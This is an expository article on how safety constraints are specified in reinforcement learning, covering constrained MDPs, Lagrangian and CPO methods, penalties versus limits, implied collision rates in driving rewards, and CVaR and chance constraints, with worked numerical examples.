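# How safety constraints are specified in reinforcement learning, and what they omit

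## Rewards, costs and constraints: what a safety specification consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers have used it to play Go, control robots and cool data centres. On real equipment, some of the program's errors do damage, which safe reinforcement learning tries to limit. García and Fernández (2015) define safe reinforcement learning in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* as learning to score well in problems where it also matters to perform reasonably or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

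The usual approach is to represent harm with a separate number, called cost, and require the program to keep it below a limit. The meaning of "safe" then depends on how someone defined the cost and chose the limit.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to a circle marked on the floor. This example is based on a test task that Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI described in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which a simulated robot with two separately driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel must drive into a green circle.

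The program that controls the robot is the agent. Time is divided into short steps. The state is the situation at a given step, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what is around it. In practice the agent works from sensor readings, which capture only part of the state. At each step the agent picks an action, here how hard to drive each wheel, and the state changes. The new state may depend partly on chance, for example if a wheel slips. The agent also receives a number called a reward. In the OpenAI task it gets a small reward for moving towards the circle and a larger one for entering it. The circle then reappears somewhere else, and the run, called an episode, continues until 1,000 steps have passed.

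A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Many formulations also multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

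Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward averaged over chance outcomes. If the shortest way to the goal circle leads through a row of vases and the reward doesn't penalize hitting them, the best policy drives through them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematical model behind all this is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The constrained version (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave it its foundational treatment. Its parts are these:

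| Symbol | Name | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Every arrangement of robot and objects, with their speeds |
| A | Actions | Power to the left and right wheels |
| P(s′ \| s, a) | Transition probabilities | The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ |
| r(s, a) | Reward function | A bonus for moving towards the circle and for entering it |
| γ | Discount factor | How much less a later reward counts |
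| ρ | Starting distribution | Where the robot and objects stand when an episode begins |
| cᵢ(s, a) | Cost functions | For example, 1 on a step when the robot touches a vase, otherwise 0 |
| dᵢ | Cost limits | For example, 25 such steps per episode on average |

Write π for a policy and E for the expected value when the agent follows it. The policy then has a reward return, and a cost return for each cost function:

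J(π) = E( Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

Cᵢ(π) = E( Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) )

The task is to maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. The policies that stay within every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest return. In this formalism, "safe" means belonging to the feasible set.

A policy either satisfies a constraint or does not. If the limit on average cost is 25, a policy that averages 24.9 is as acceptable as one that averages 0, and whichever earns more reward is preferred. Ray and colleagues see this as an advantage of constraints, arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems right for the load on a motor, but it is harder to accept when each unit of cost is a collision with a person.

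An unconstrained MDP always has a best policy that makes a definite choice in each state, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) sets out this result, which is due to Altman. Suppose the short route to the circle has a cost of 50, the long route has a cost of zero, and the limit is 25. Always taking the short route exceeds the limit, while always taking the long one uses none of the permitted cost. The best policy takes each route with probability one half, which gives an expected cost of exactly 25.

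Linear programming finds the optimal policy exactly for small problems with known transition probabilities. Controlling a robot with continuous sensors is far too large a problem for that, so researchers mostly use approximate training methods there, such as the Lagrangian method described in the next section.

Of the several ways to write a CMDP, the most useful here comes from *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). It splits the CMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process and a "constraint tuple" that holds everything to do with safety. The constraint, and with it the set of safe policies, can then change while the room, the robot and the reward stay the same. The survey covers seven common forms of constraint.

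### Four questions

Every safety specification has to define which events incur a cost, how the costs add up, how much cost is acceptable, and whether the limit applies during training or only afterwards.

The choice of events comes first because the rest of the specification depends on it. Ray and colleagues use an indicator cost by default: 1 on a step when the agent does something on the list of unsafe things, and 0 on any other step. A robot that enters a forbidden area slowly therefore incurs the same cost per step as one that enters at speed. A designer could instead make the cost a measure of damage or risk, and the CMDP accepts either, but it cannot account for an event that nobody listed. In one version of the OpenAI task, a vase stands in the room and hitting it incurs no cost. A policy that hits the vase in every episode can still fully satisfy that specification, and a better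 training algorithm would not change this, because the cost signal carries no information about the vase.

Ray and colleagues sum the costs over the 1,000 steps of each episode without discounting, then average the totals over episodes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 would count for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. Other specifications limit the probability of a bad episode, or limit the cost of each step separately. The CMDP allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, but in their experiments Ray and colleagues merge all kinds into a single cost. A step on which the robot both enters a forbidden area and hits a vase therefore costs 1, not 2, and a robot that avoids vases can drive through forbidden areas more often without exceeding the limit.

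The designer must decide how much cost to accept, and the mathematics does not determine the limit. Ray and colleagues use a limit of 25 in all eighteen of their constrained environments, whether crowded or sparse. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that allows an unsafe event on 2.5% of steps. García and Fernández name the choice of threshold as the first drawback of constrained methods, since a poor choice makes them too permissive or too restrictive. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a limit of zero may ruin the agent's performance on the task. In some environments no policy could meet that limit, so the feasible set would be empty and the problem would have no solution. Kushwaha and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, assume that this does not happen.

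The "and/or" in García and Fernández's definition leaves open when the limit applies, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues require the agent to satisfy the constraints during both training and deployment. The equations above don't resolve this, because they describe one fixed policy, while an agent in training goes through many, most of them bad. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP alone does not provide a way to keep exploration within the limits, or to judge whether an agent has done so. They measure this by the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. For a limit of 25, they treat a rate of 0.025 as approximate compliance. Their wheeled robot trains for ten million steps, so a training run that just complies contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

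Violating constraints during learning harms nobody in a simulator, but allowing it on a physical machine would be absurd, and some researchers set a far stricter standard. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, want an agent that controls a machine such as a data-centre cooling unit to "never violate constraints during learning". They add a layer to the policy that corrects each proposed action before the machine carries it out, using a model of the machine fitted beforehand to recorded data. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) also correct the agent's actions, by planning ahead, and need data from a controller that is already safe. Some prior knowledge of this kind seems unavoidable because, as García and Fernández point out, an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before anyone can label it undesirable.

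The parts of a safety specification can come from different sources. In OpenAI's test suite, the environment supplies the cost function, while Ray and colleagues leave it to the algorithm to determine how costs are added up and to the human designer to set the limit. Two research groups can therefore use the same simulated room and still define a safe robot differently.

### How the constrained formulation became standard

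Altman's book deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, a low probability of loss and high throughput, and shows how to minimise one cost while keeping the others within bounds. Such problems are common in many branches of engineering. The book was not about preventing accidents, and a "cost" in its mathematics need not be a harm.

When García and Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning in 2015, constraints were one option among many. They sorted methods that change the agent's objective into those that prepare for the worst case, those that penalise risk, those that impose constraints, and others based mostly on ideas from finance. Other methods left the objective alone and changed how the agent explores, for instance by letting a teacher give advice. Many of the constraints in their survey applied to the return itself, such as a minimum expected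 return or a maximum variance. García and Fernández thought such constraints were a poor match for most risky domains and objected that they do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 to make constrained learning the standard formalism. Above all, they wanted designers to specify safety separately from task performance, with its own cost function. They also argued that a limit works better than a fixed penalty in the reward, an argument the next section discusses. The proposal caught on, and Kushwaha and colleagues call the CMDP "the prevalent formalism" of recent years. A separate cost function addresses the complaint about measuring risk by the return, but not the other two. Someone still has to pick the threshold, and a limit on the average total cost per episode does not rule out a single fatal step.

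### Other meanings of "safe"

Ray and colleagues list several other meanings of "safe" in the literature. In one, people label states as safe or unsafe, and a safe agent never enters an unsafe one. They attribute this definition to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), and Gu and colleagues repeat the attribution. But the 2008 paper calls a transition "fatal" if its reward falls below a set threshold, and nobody labels states. Its test case is a simulated gas turbine, where more fuel brings more power but also a humming that can wreck the machine. The agent has to explore without ever receiving a reward below −1.

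This definition fits inside the CMDP whether it uses labels or a threshold. Every bad event gets a cost of 1, and the limit is 0 and applies from the first step of learning. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if bad events have no chance of happening. The definition is therefore a very strict choice of how much cost to allow and when the limit applies, rather than an alternative to the CMDP.

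Research on side effects addresses harm that the designer did not think to list, such as hitting a vase when the specification sets no penalty for it. One approach gives the agent a general preference for ways of doing the task that disturb little else. Another assumes that people have already arranged the room roughly as they like it, so the agent can use the room's initial state as evidence of what to leave alone.

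A larger body of work calls an agent safe if it acts, reasons and generalises in accordance with human preferences. Researchers on this side object that someone has to write the cost function and may get it wrong, so constraints only move the problem of conveying human intentions elsewhere. Ray and colleagues take this criticism seriously but reply that the two approaches are compatible, because the techniques that learn a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture, without testing it, that "don'ts" transfer better than "dos". A cost for striking a human makes sense whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

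They reject reversibility outright as a definition of safety. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that standard exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Most physical systems are not ergodic. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only policies under which the agent can get back, with a probability that the user sets. Finding the best exploration policy under that rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for the general case. Their algorithm instead searches a smaller set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe. It explored better than classical methods in tests that included a simulated Martian landscape.

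Ray and colleagues object that requiring reversibility "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". For example, a welding or cutting robot must take irreversible actions to do its job. Ray and colleagues allow that reversibility can serve as a rule of thumb in some robotics problems, and it looks like a good one for a rover that must not get stuck in a crater.

The rule can also be too lenient. If the state records only the robot's position, knocking someone over counts as reversible as long as the robot can drive back to where it started. The agent also will not always know that it has entered an irreversible state. *When to Ask for Help*, a 2022 paper on agents that learn with little supervision, gives the example of a robot that knocks an important object off a table. It proposes that the agent learn to detect such states, asking a person as rarely as possible whether a given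 state is reversible. According to the paper, earlier safe-learning algorithms assume that a safety label is available for every state the agent visits.

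## A limit on the average total cost

The most common safety specification in reinforcement learning is a CMDP with a single limit d on the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to its mathematical convenience. Cost adds up over an episode in the same way as reward, so a designer can subtract a multiple λ of the cost from the reward at every step and give the result to any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent then trains on r − λc, and its expected return is J(π) − λC(π), as long as reward and cost use the same discount factor. Much of the remaining work is finding the right λ.

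### Two routes and one limit

Suppose, as before, that the robot can take two routes across the room, but each now has both a reward and a cost. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, the detour has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 25.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 5 + 35p and its expected reward is 6 + 4p. The expected reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the largest p the limit allows, which is 20/35, or about 57%. The average cost is then 25 and the average reward is about 8.3.

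The policy's cost is 40 in 57% of episodes and 5 in the rest. The average is just under the limit of 25, so the constraint holds even though most episodes exceed 25. If the cost measures wear on a motor, this is probably fine, because heavy and light episodes even out. If a part breaks whenever an episode's cost passes 25, it will break in most episodes even though the policy satisfies the constraint.

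The average also covers different starting situations. Suppose half of all episodes begin in an empty room where the robot incurs no cost. The robot can now take the fast route every time in the other half, for an average cost of 20. The limit is the same, but adding easy rooms has made the robot behave worse in the hard one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives a formal example of the same effect. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state, but in a constrained one, the best policy can depend on how often each starting state occurs.

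Choosing a route at random may be hard to defend. The post mentions websites and self-driving cars as cases where random decisions raise questions of accountability and explainability. But ruling out randomness can lower the reward. A robot that must always take the same route has to take the detour, and its reward drops from 8.3 to 6. In general, the loss can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

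### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method finds the price λ during training. It replaces the constrained problem with this one:

maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy can't be the maximum. If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward J(π) remains. The policy that maximizes this minimum therefore solves the original problem.

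In practice training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + α × (average cost − d), or with 0 if that is negative. Here α is a small learning rate.

The fast route is worth 10 − 40λ to the agent and the detour 6 − 5λ. They tie at λ = 4/35, or about 0.114. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.001, and the agent always finds the better route for the current λ. It begins with the fast route, which costs 15 more than the limit, so λ rises by 0.015 per batch. After eight batches λ is 0.12 and the agent switches to the detour. The detour costs 20 less than the limit, so λ falls by 0.02 to 0.10, and the agent switches back. From then on it repeats a cycle of seven batches, four on the fast route and three on the detour.

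Four sevenths is the right mix, so the average cost over the whole run settles at 25. But the agent never has a policy that mixes the routes. Anyone who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either always breaks the limit or never uses its full allowance. Knowing the ideal value of λ in advance doesn't help, because at λ = 4/35 both routes are worth the same, and so is every mix of them, including those that break the limit.

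*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difficulty is general. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The solution is to choose between the two permitted moves with equal probability at every step. Yet no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that an agent will learn this, and Lagrangian training doesn't settle on it either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a result about the whole run: under standard assumptions, if λ keeps changing and the agent keeps responding, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one and the reward is close to the best possible.

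One remedy is to keep updating λ after training. The agent treats λ as part of the state and learns a policy for every value of it, and the robot continues to update λ once deployed. In the two-route example, the robot would take the fast route until the accumulated excess cost pushed λ past 4/35, then switch to the detour for a while. This replaces the random choice between routes with a schedule, which may be easier to explain, but it does not lower the cost of each trip on the fast route.

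Agents with neural networks change their behaviour more gradually than this, and their policies are usually somewhat random, so they may settle near the right mix. They may also swing around it, or λ may lag behind what the agent has learned. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed this lag in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower strip. The robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply, too fast for λ to adjust. Starting with a very high λ prevented such violations in simpler tasks, but could substantially reduce the reward.

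Achiam also describes a correction borrowed from industrial controllers. The ordinary update responds to the sum of past violations. Adding a term for the size of the current violation damps the swings, and adding a term for how fast the cost is rising can keep the cost from overshooting the limit.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian methods as the most widely used way to combine reinforcement learning with constraints.

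### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy during training within the limit, not only the final one. It computes a new λ from the latest data at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next.

The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. From these the algorithm estimates how the reward and the cost would respond to small changes in the policy's parameters. It then looks for the change x that solves

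maximise g·x subject to (C − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the estimated slopes of the reward and the cost, and C is the current average cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost of the new policy to be within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the straight-line predictions are accurate only near the old policy. Closeness is measured by how much the action probabilities change, and H converts a change in parameters into a change in probabilities. Achiam sets δ to 0.01.

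With a single constraint, this small problem has a closed-form solution. The algorithm then tests the proposed step on the collected data and shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If the agent is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would satisfy it, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest.

CPO can settle on a mix of the two routes, which a fixed penalty cannot make a robot do. A robot that starts on the detour would take the fast route more and more often until its expected cost reached 25, and stay at that mix. Its total cost would then exceed 25 in 57% of episodes, which the specification allows.

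The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about how far an update can overshoot. If the previous policy was close enough for the small problem to have a solution, then

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where C is now the discounted total cost. The number ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then returning to the old one. With Achiam's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted overshoot is about 5,600 times ε. The limits in those experiments were 10 or less. For the overshoot to stay below 10, ε would have to be under 0.002 when one unsafe step costs 1. The guarantee is real but much too loose to reassure anyone at these settings, so the case for CPO rests on how it does in tests.

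Those tests gave conflicting results. In Achiam's running and gathering tasks, CPO kept the cost near the limit throughout training, and the Lagrangian method often didn't. In most of these tasks, CPO was helped by a safety margin, a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which the algorithm added to the cost. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the OpenAI test suite, with CPO over the limit almost everywhere.

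### Constraints or fixed penalties

Instead of setting a limit, designers can pick a fixed penalty weight λ and subtract λc from the reward. Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is the wrong way to specify safety. They start from systems-safety engineering, where making something safe means keeping it out of the circumstances that lead to harm, and they see two problems with a fixed penalty. First, a designer who knows how safe the agent should be can't work out the corresponding penalty or check it before training. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't address safety during training, even if the finished policy avoids hazards. They conclude that constraints solve both problems.

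There is good evidence that penalties are hard to choose. Achiam trained the four-legged robot with several fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. In the two-route example, a small change in the penalty can switch the robot from one route to the other. The robot always takes the fast route if the penalty is below 4/35 per unit of cost, and always takes the detour if it is above. This critical penalty is the same whether the designer wants an average cost of 10, 20 or 30, so the designer can't use the penalty to specify which one they want.

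Penalties also depend on the scale of the reward. If someone doubles the rewards for both routes, the penalty at which they tie rises to 8/35. With a penalty of 0.15, the robot used to take the detour, but now it takes the fast route every time. The limit of 25 still produces the same mix of routes. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints throughout deep learning, says that penalties rarely carry over from one problem to another. In one of its examples, the aim was to train a neural network to a density of 50%. Starting from penalties that gave 25% and 85%, the search for the right penalty took five more full training runs.

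However, this difficulty comes from penalising each unit of cost, and penalties can be applied in other ways. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state the agent observes and penalises episodes that break the limit. Any penalty above a certain lower bound then gives a policy that satisfies the constraint, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value. In the two-route example, any penalty above 4 for finishing with a cost above 25 makes the detour the better choice.

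This robot earns 6 instead of 8.3, so it is too cautious by the standard of the average-cost problem, but its cost never exceeds 25, which may be what the designer wanted. Constraints have the mathematical advantage of reaching mixes that no fixed penalty can single out, but in this example the extra reward comes entirely from episodes that cost 40. That is a sensible use of the allowance if the limit is a budget, but a reason to prefer the penalty if the limit is a danger threshold.

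Setting a limit still requires a judgement about harm. A limit is useful because anyone can run the policy and measure whether it complies, but the formalism doesn't connect 25 unsafe steps to a number of injuries or broken vases. Achiam points out that in nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, people set limits through hazard analysis. They identify the conditions that could lead to losses, estimate how severe and how frequent the losses would be, and derive requirements from that. Achiam found that most AI safety researchers seemed not to know these methods. Achiam also judged OpenAI's test suite useful for assessing learning algorithms but not for assessing whether a real system is safe.

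A Lagrangian method still takes some trial and error, because it needs a learning rate for λ. Achiam reports that λ reacts too late if the rate is too low and overcorrects if it is too high. The rate also has to change with the scale of the reward to keep training behaviour the same. *Position* says a constrained method can solve in one run a problem that takes many runs with a penalty. That is probably fair once these settings are right, but Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand for each class of algorithm. Still, a bad learning rate is detectable because the measured cost misses the limit, whereas a penalty doesn't show what level of cost its designer intended.

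The objection about training is weaker, because it applies to many constrained methods too. In the example above, the Lagrangian agent took the fast route for its first eight batches, since λ started at zero and only violations could raise it. Achiam says that such a method offers a guarantee only for the policy it converges to, not for the intermediate ones. A large fixed penalty applies from the first step, so it could well lead to fewer unsafe steps during training than a λ that rises from zero.

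Ray and colleagues claim that constraints solve the problem on the condition that the designer also manages "to attain constraint-satisfying exploration", which a CMDP alone doesn't provide. They add that standard methods which learn only from fresh experience are limited in principle here, because they have to keep generating unsafe experience in order to learn from it. Their measure of safety in training, the cost rate, averages over the whole run, so, as they acknowledge, a run whose costs fluctuate widely can score the same as a steady one.

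So the first objection is mostly right about penalties per unit of cost, and the second favours constraints over penalties only if the algorithm can keep its early policies safe. The better argument for constraints is that a limit is stated in units people can measure and argue about.

### The collision rate behind a driving reward

A designer can find out something about a penalty before training, at least for driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how many collisions a reward function implicitly accepts. Their method compares the total reward for three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. If the parked car scores somewhere between the other two, there is a success rate p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

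G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. At this rate the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Multiplying by the length of a trip gives the distance per crash. Under this reward function, the car should drive rather than stay parked only if it crashes less than once in this distance.

One of the published reward functions, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 metres, which takes 4 seconds to cross without a collision. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit scores −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected score when the probability of success is 0.835, which means about five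 successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km.

The strictest reward function that Knox and colleagues found is for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty starts at 500 even for a car that is barely moving, and grows with the square of the speed. This function allows one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took crash statistics for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the group that crashes most per kilometre, and adjusted them for a 37-fold higher risk when drunk. By this rough estimate, a drunk teenager has one collision every 2,000 km or so, and even the strictest reward function would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often. The statistics cover only collisions reported to the police, so they leave out many small bumps, but this can hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

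These were the two best results among the nine functions that allowed the comparison. The other seven gave a higher score for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so no collision rate would be high enough to make staying parked the better choice. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this may be harmless. Another was the function published with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It subtracts another 2 for crossing into the wrong lane, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route still scores 501, against 0 for the parked car.

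Cars trained on these functions would not necessarily crash once every hundred metres, because an agent at the intersection still loses 10 for each collision and will avoid those it can. The calculation shows which drivers would score better than no driver under the function, and it depends on assumptions about path length and speed. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting, which most of the original researchers used in training. But the results are so far from human driving that other reasonable assumptions would be unlikely to bring them close to it.

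The penalties are low for a practical reason. If the penalty for a collision is too high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent gets better. The second idea resembles a Lagrangian method, except that the penalty ends at a value the designer chose in advance. In practice, all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

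The same formula can also convert an acceptable collision rate into a penalty. To require even the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per collision, the intersection function would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. This partly answers the complaint that no one can check a penalty before training, because the designer can calculate a minimum. The formula still can't predict how often the trained car will crash.

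A limit would state the collision rate directly, but an agent would have trouble learning from it. With trips of 1 km, one collision per 2,000 km means an average of 0.0005 collisions per episode. Suppose a Lagrangian method updates λ after every 30 episodes, as in most of the experiments by Ray and colleagues. A car exactly at the limit would have a collision in about one batch in 67. The measured cost would be 67 times the limit in that batch and zero in the other 66, where λ would fall. Larger batches would help, but the car would have to drive many more kilometres between updates. The designer could also count something more frequent than collisions, such as steps spent too close to another car, but then the limit would no longer be a collision rate.

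## Limits on probability, on the worst episodes and on every step

A constraint on average cost doesn't limit how the cost is spread across episodes. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. Policy A has exactly 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has none in 98% of episodes, but in the other 2% all 1,000 steps are unsafe, perhaps because the robot starts in a forbidden area and gets stuck there. Both policies have an average cost of 20 per episode, so both satisfy a limit of 25.

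As with the two routes, the safer choice depends on the harm. If damage occurs only after many unsafe steps, A causes none and B causes some in 2% of episodes. If a single unsafe step can break something, A breaks it in every episode and B in only 2% of them. A designer who knows which case applies can choose a constraint that only the better policy satisfies.

### Seven forms of constraint

The table applies the seven forms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues to the two policies. Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

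| What the constraint limits | Formula | Limit in the example | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E(Σₜ γᵗ cₜ) ≤ d | 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Average time in unsafe states | E(Σₜ γᵗ 1[sₜ unsafe]) ≤ d | 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Chance of any unsafe state | P(sₜ unsafe for some t) ≤ δ | 5% | Fails | Passes |
| Average cost at each step | E(cₜ) ≤ dₜ for every t | 0.025 | Depends on timing | Passes |
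| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ≤ d) = 1 | 25 | Passes | Fails |
| Cost at each step, with certainty, constant limit | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Cost at each step, with certainty, changing limit | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | 1 on steps 401–420, otherwise 0 | Depends on timing | Fails |

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. This probability is 2% for B and 100% for A. Once the robot has entered one unsafe state, the whole episode counts as a single violation, and further unsafe steps make no difference. The constraint therefore gives the agent no incentive to return to a safe state, and could produce policies like B.

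The limit on average cost at each step allows some episodes to be unsafe from start to finish. B has such episodes, but its probability of being unsafe at any given step is 2%, which is within the limit of 0.025. Whether A meets the limit depends on when its 20 unsafe steps occur. If they fall at random times, the average cost at each step is also 0.02. If the robot always crosses a forbidden area on steps 401 to 420, the average cost on those steps is 1, which is 40 times the limit.

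With an indicator cost, a constant limit that must hold with certainty forbids every unsafe step if it is below 1 and none if it is 1. Such a limit makes more sense for a graded quantity such as temperature. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses, and relate this form of constraint to control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system within a safe set. A changing limit suits cases such as a car on a road where the speed limit varies. In the table, A passes only if its unsafe steps are exactly the ones the schedule allows.

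### The worst episodes

Some constraints outside the survey's seven limit how the total cost varies between episodes. One puts a limit on the chance that the total exceeds a threshold:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

where C is the total cost of one episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this a value-at-risk constraint, and extend CPO to handle it. With a threshold of 25 and a permitted chance of 5%, both policies pass, because A never exceeds 25 and B does so in only 2% of episodes. B would pass just the same if its bad episodes cost a million.

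Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the bad outcomes into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and it has a convenient formula:

CVaR(C) = minimum over ν of [ ν + E(max(C − ν, 0)) / α ]

For A, the worst 10% of episodes each have a cost of 20, like all the others. For B, a fifth of the worst 10% have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the average is 200. The formula gives the same answer for B, since its minimum is at ν = 0, where its value is 20/0.1 = 200. A therefore meets a CVaR limit of 25, while B exceeds it. Because the formula contains only an ordinary average, a Lagrangian method can use it, with ν as one more number to adjust during training.

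If the CVaR is at most 25 for α = 0.1, the total cost exceeds 25 in at most 10% of episodes. A CVaR limit is therefore a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability of exceeding 25. Tangri and Calliess say that people in finance often favour CVaR limits because they are easier to handle. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) extends the approach from CVaR to a wider family of risk measures.

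Papers define α differently, which can change the result. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines CVaR over the worst 1 − α of episodes instead of the worst α. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has one formula for each definition. If CVaR at α = 0.1 covers the worst 90% of episodes, B scores about 22 and passes.

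Real training runs do produce policies like B. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 and measured the average cost of the worst tenth of 100 episodes. In a task where a robot must reach a goal among hazards, CPO had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Three other algorithms earned far more reward but exceeded the limit on both measures, with averages of about 50 and worst tenths between 110 and 134.

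The closest match to B came from a task in which the robot pushes a box, after training with a method that Tetteh and Fleming designed to penalise high-cost outcomes. Over three training runs, the cost averaged 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth, so nearly all the cost came from that tenth.

### Converting one constraint into another

Wachi and colleagues say that one form of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first form, there is one of the second with the same feasible set. This is easy to show in some cases. A limit on time in unsafe states is a limit on total cost when the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step, and a constant limit is a special case of a changing limit.

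The chance of any unsafe state is harder to handle, because it depends on the whole episode. But it can't be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps:

P(any unsafe step) ≤ Σₜ P(step t is unsafe) = E(number of unsafe steps)

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of any unsafe step in an episode, a designer can therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 per episode. An ordinary average-cost method can work with that limit.

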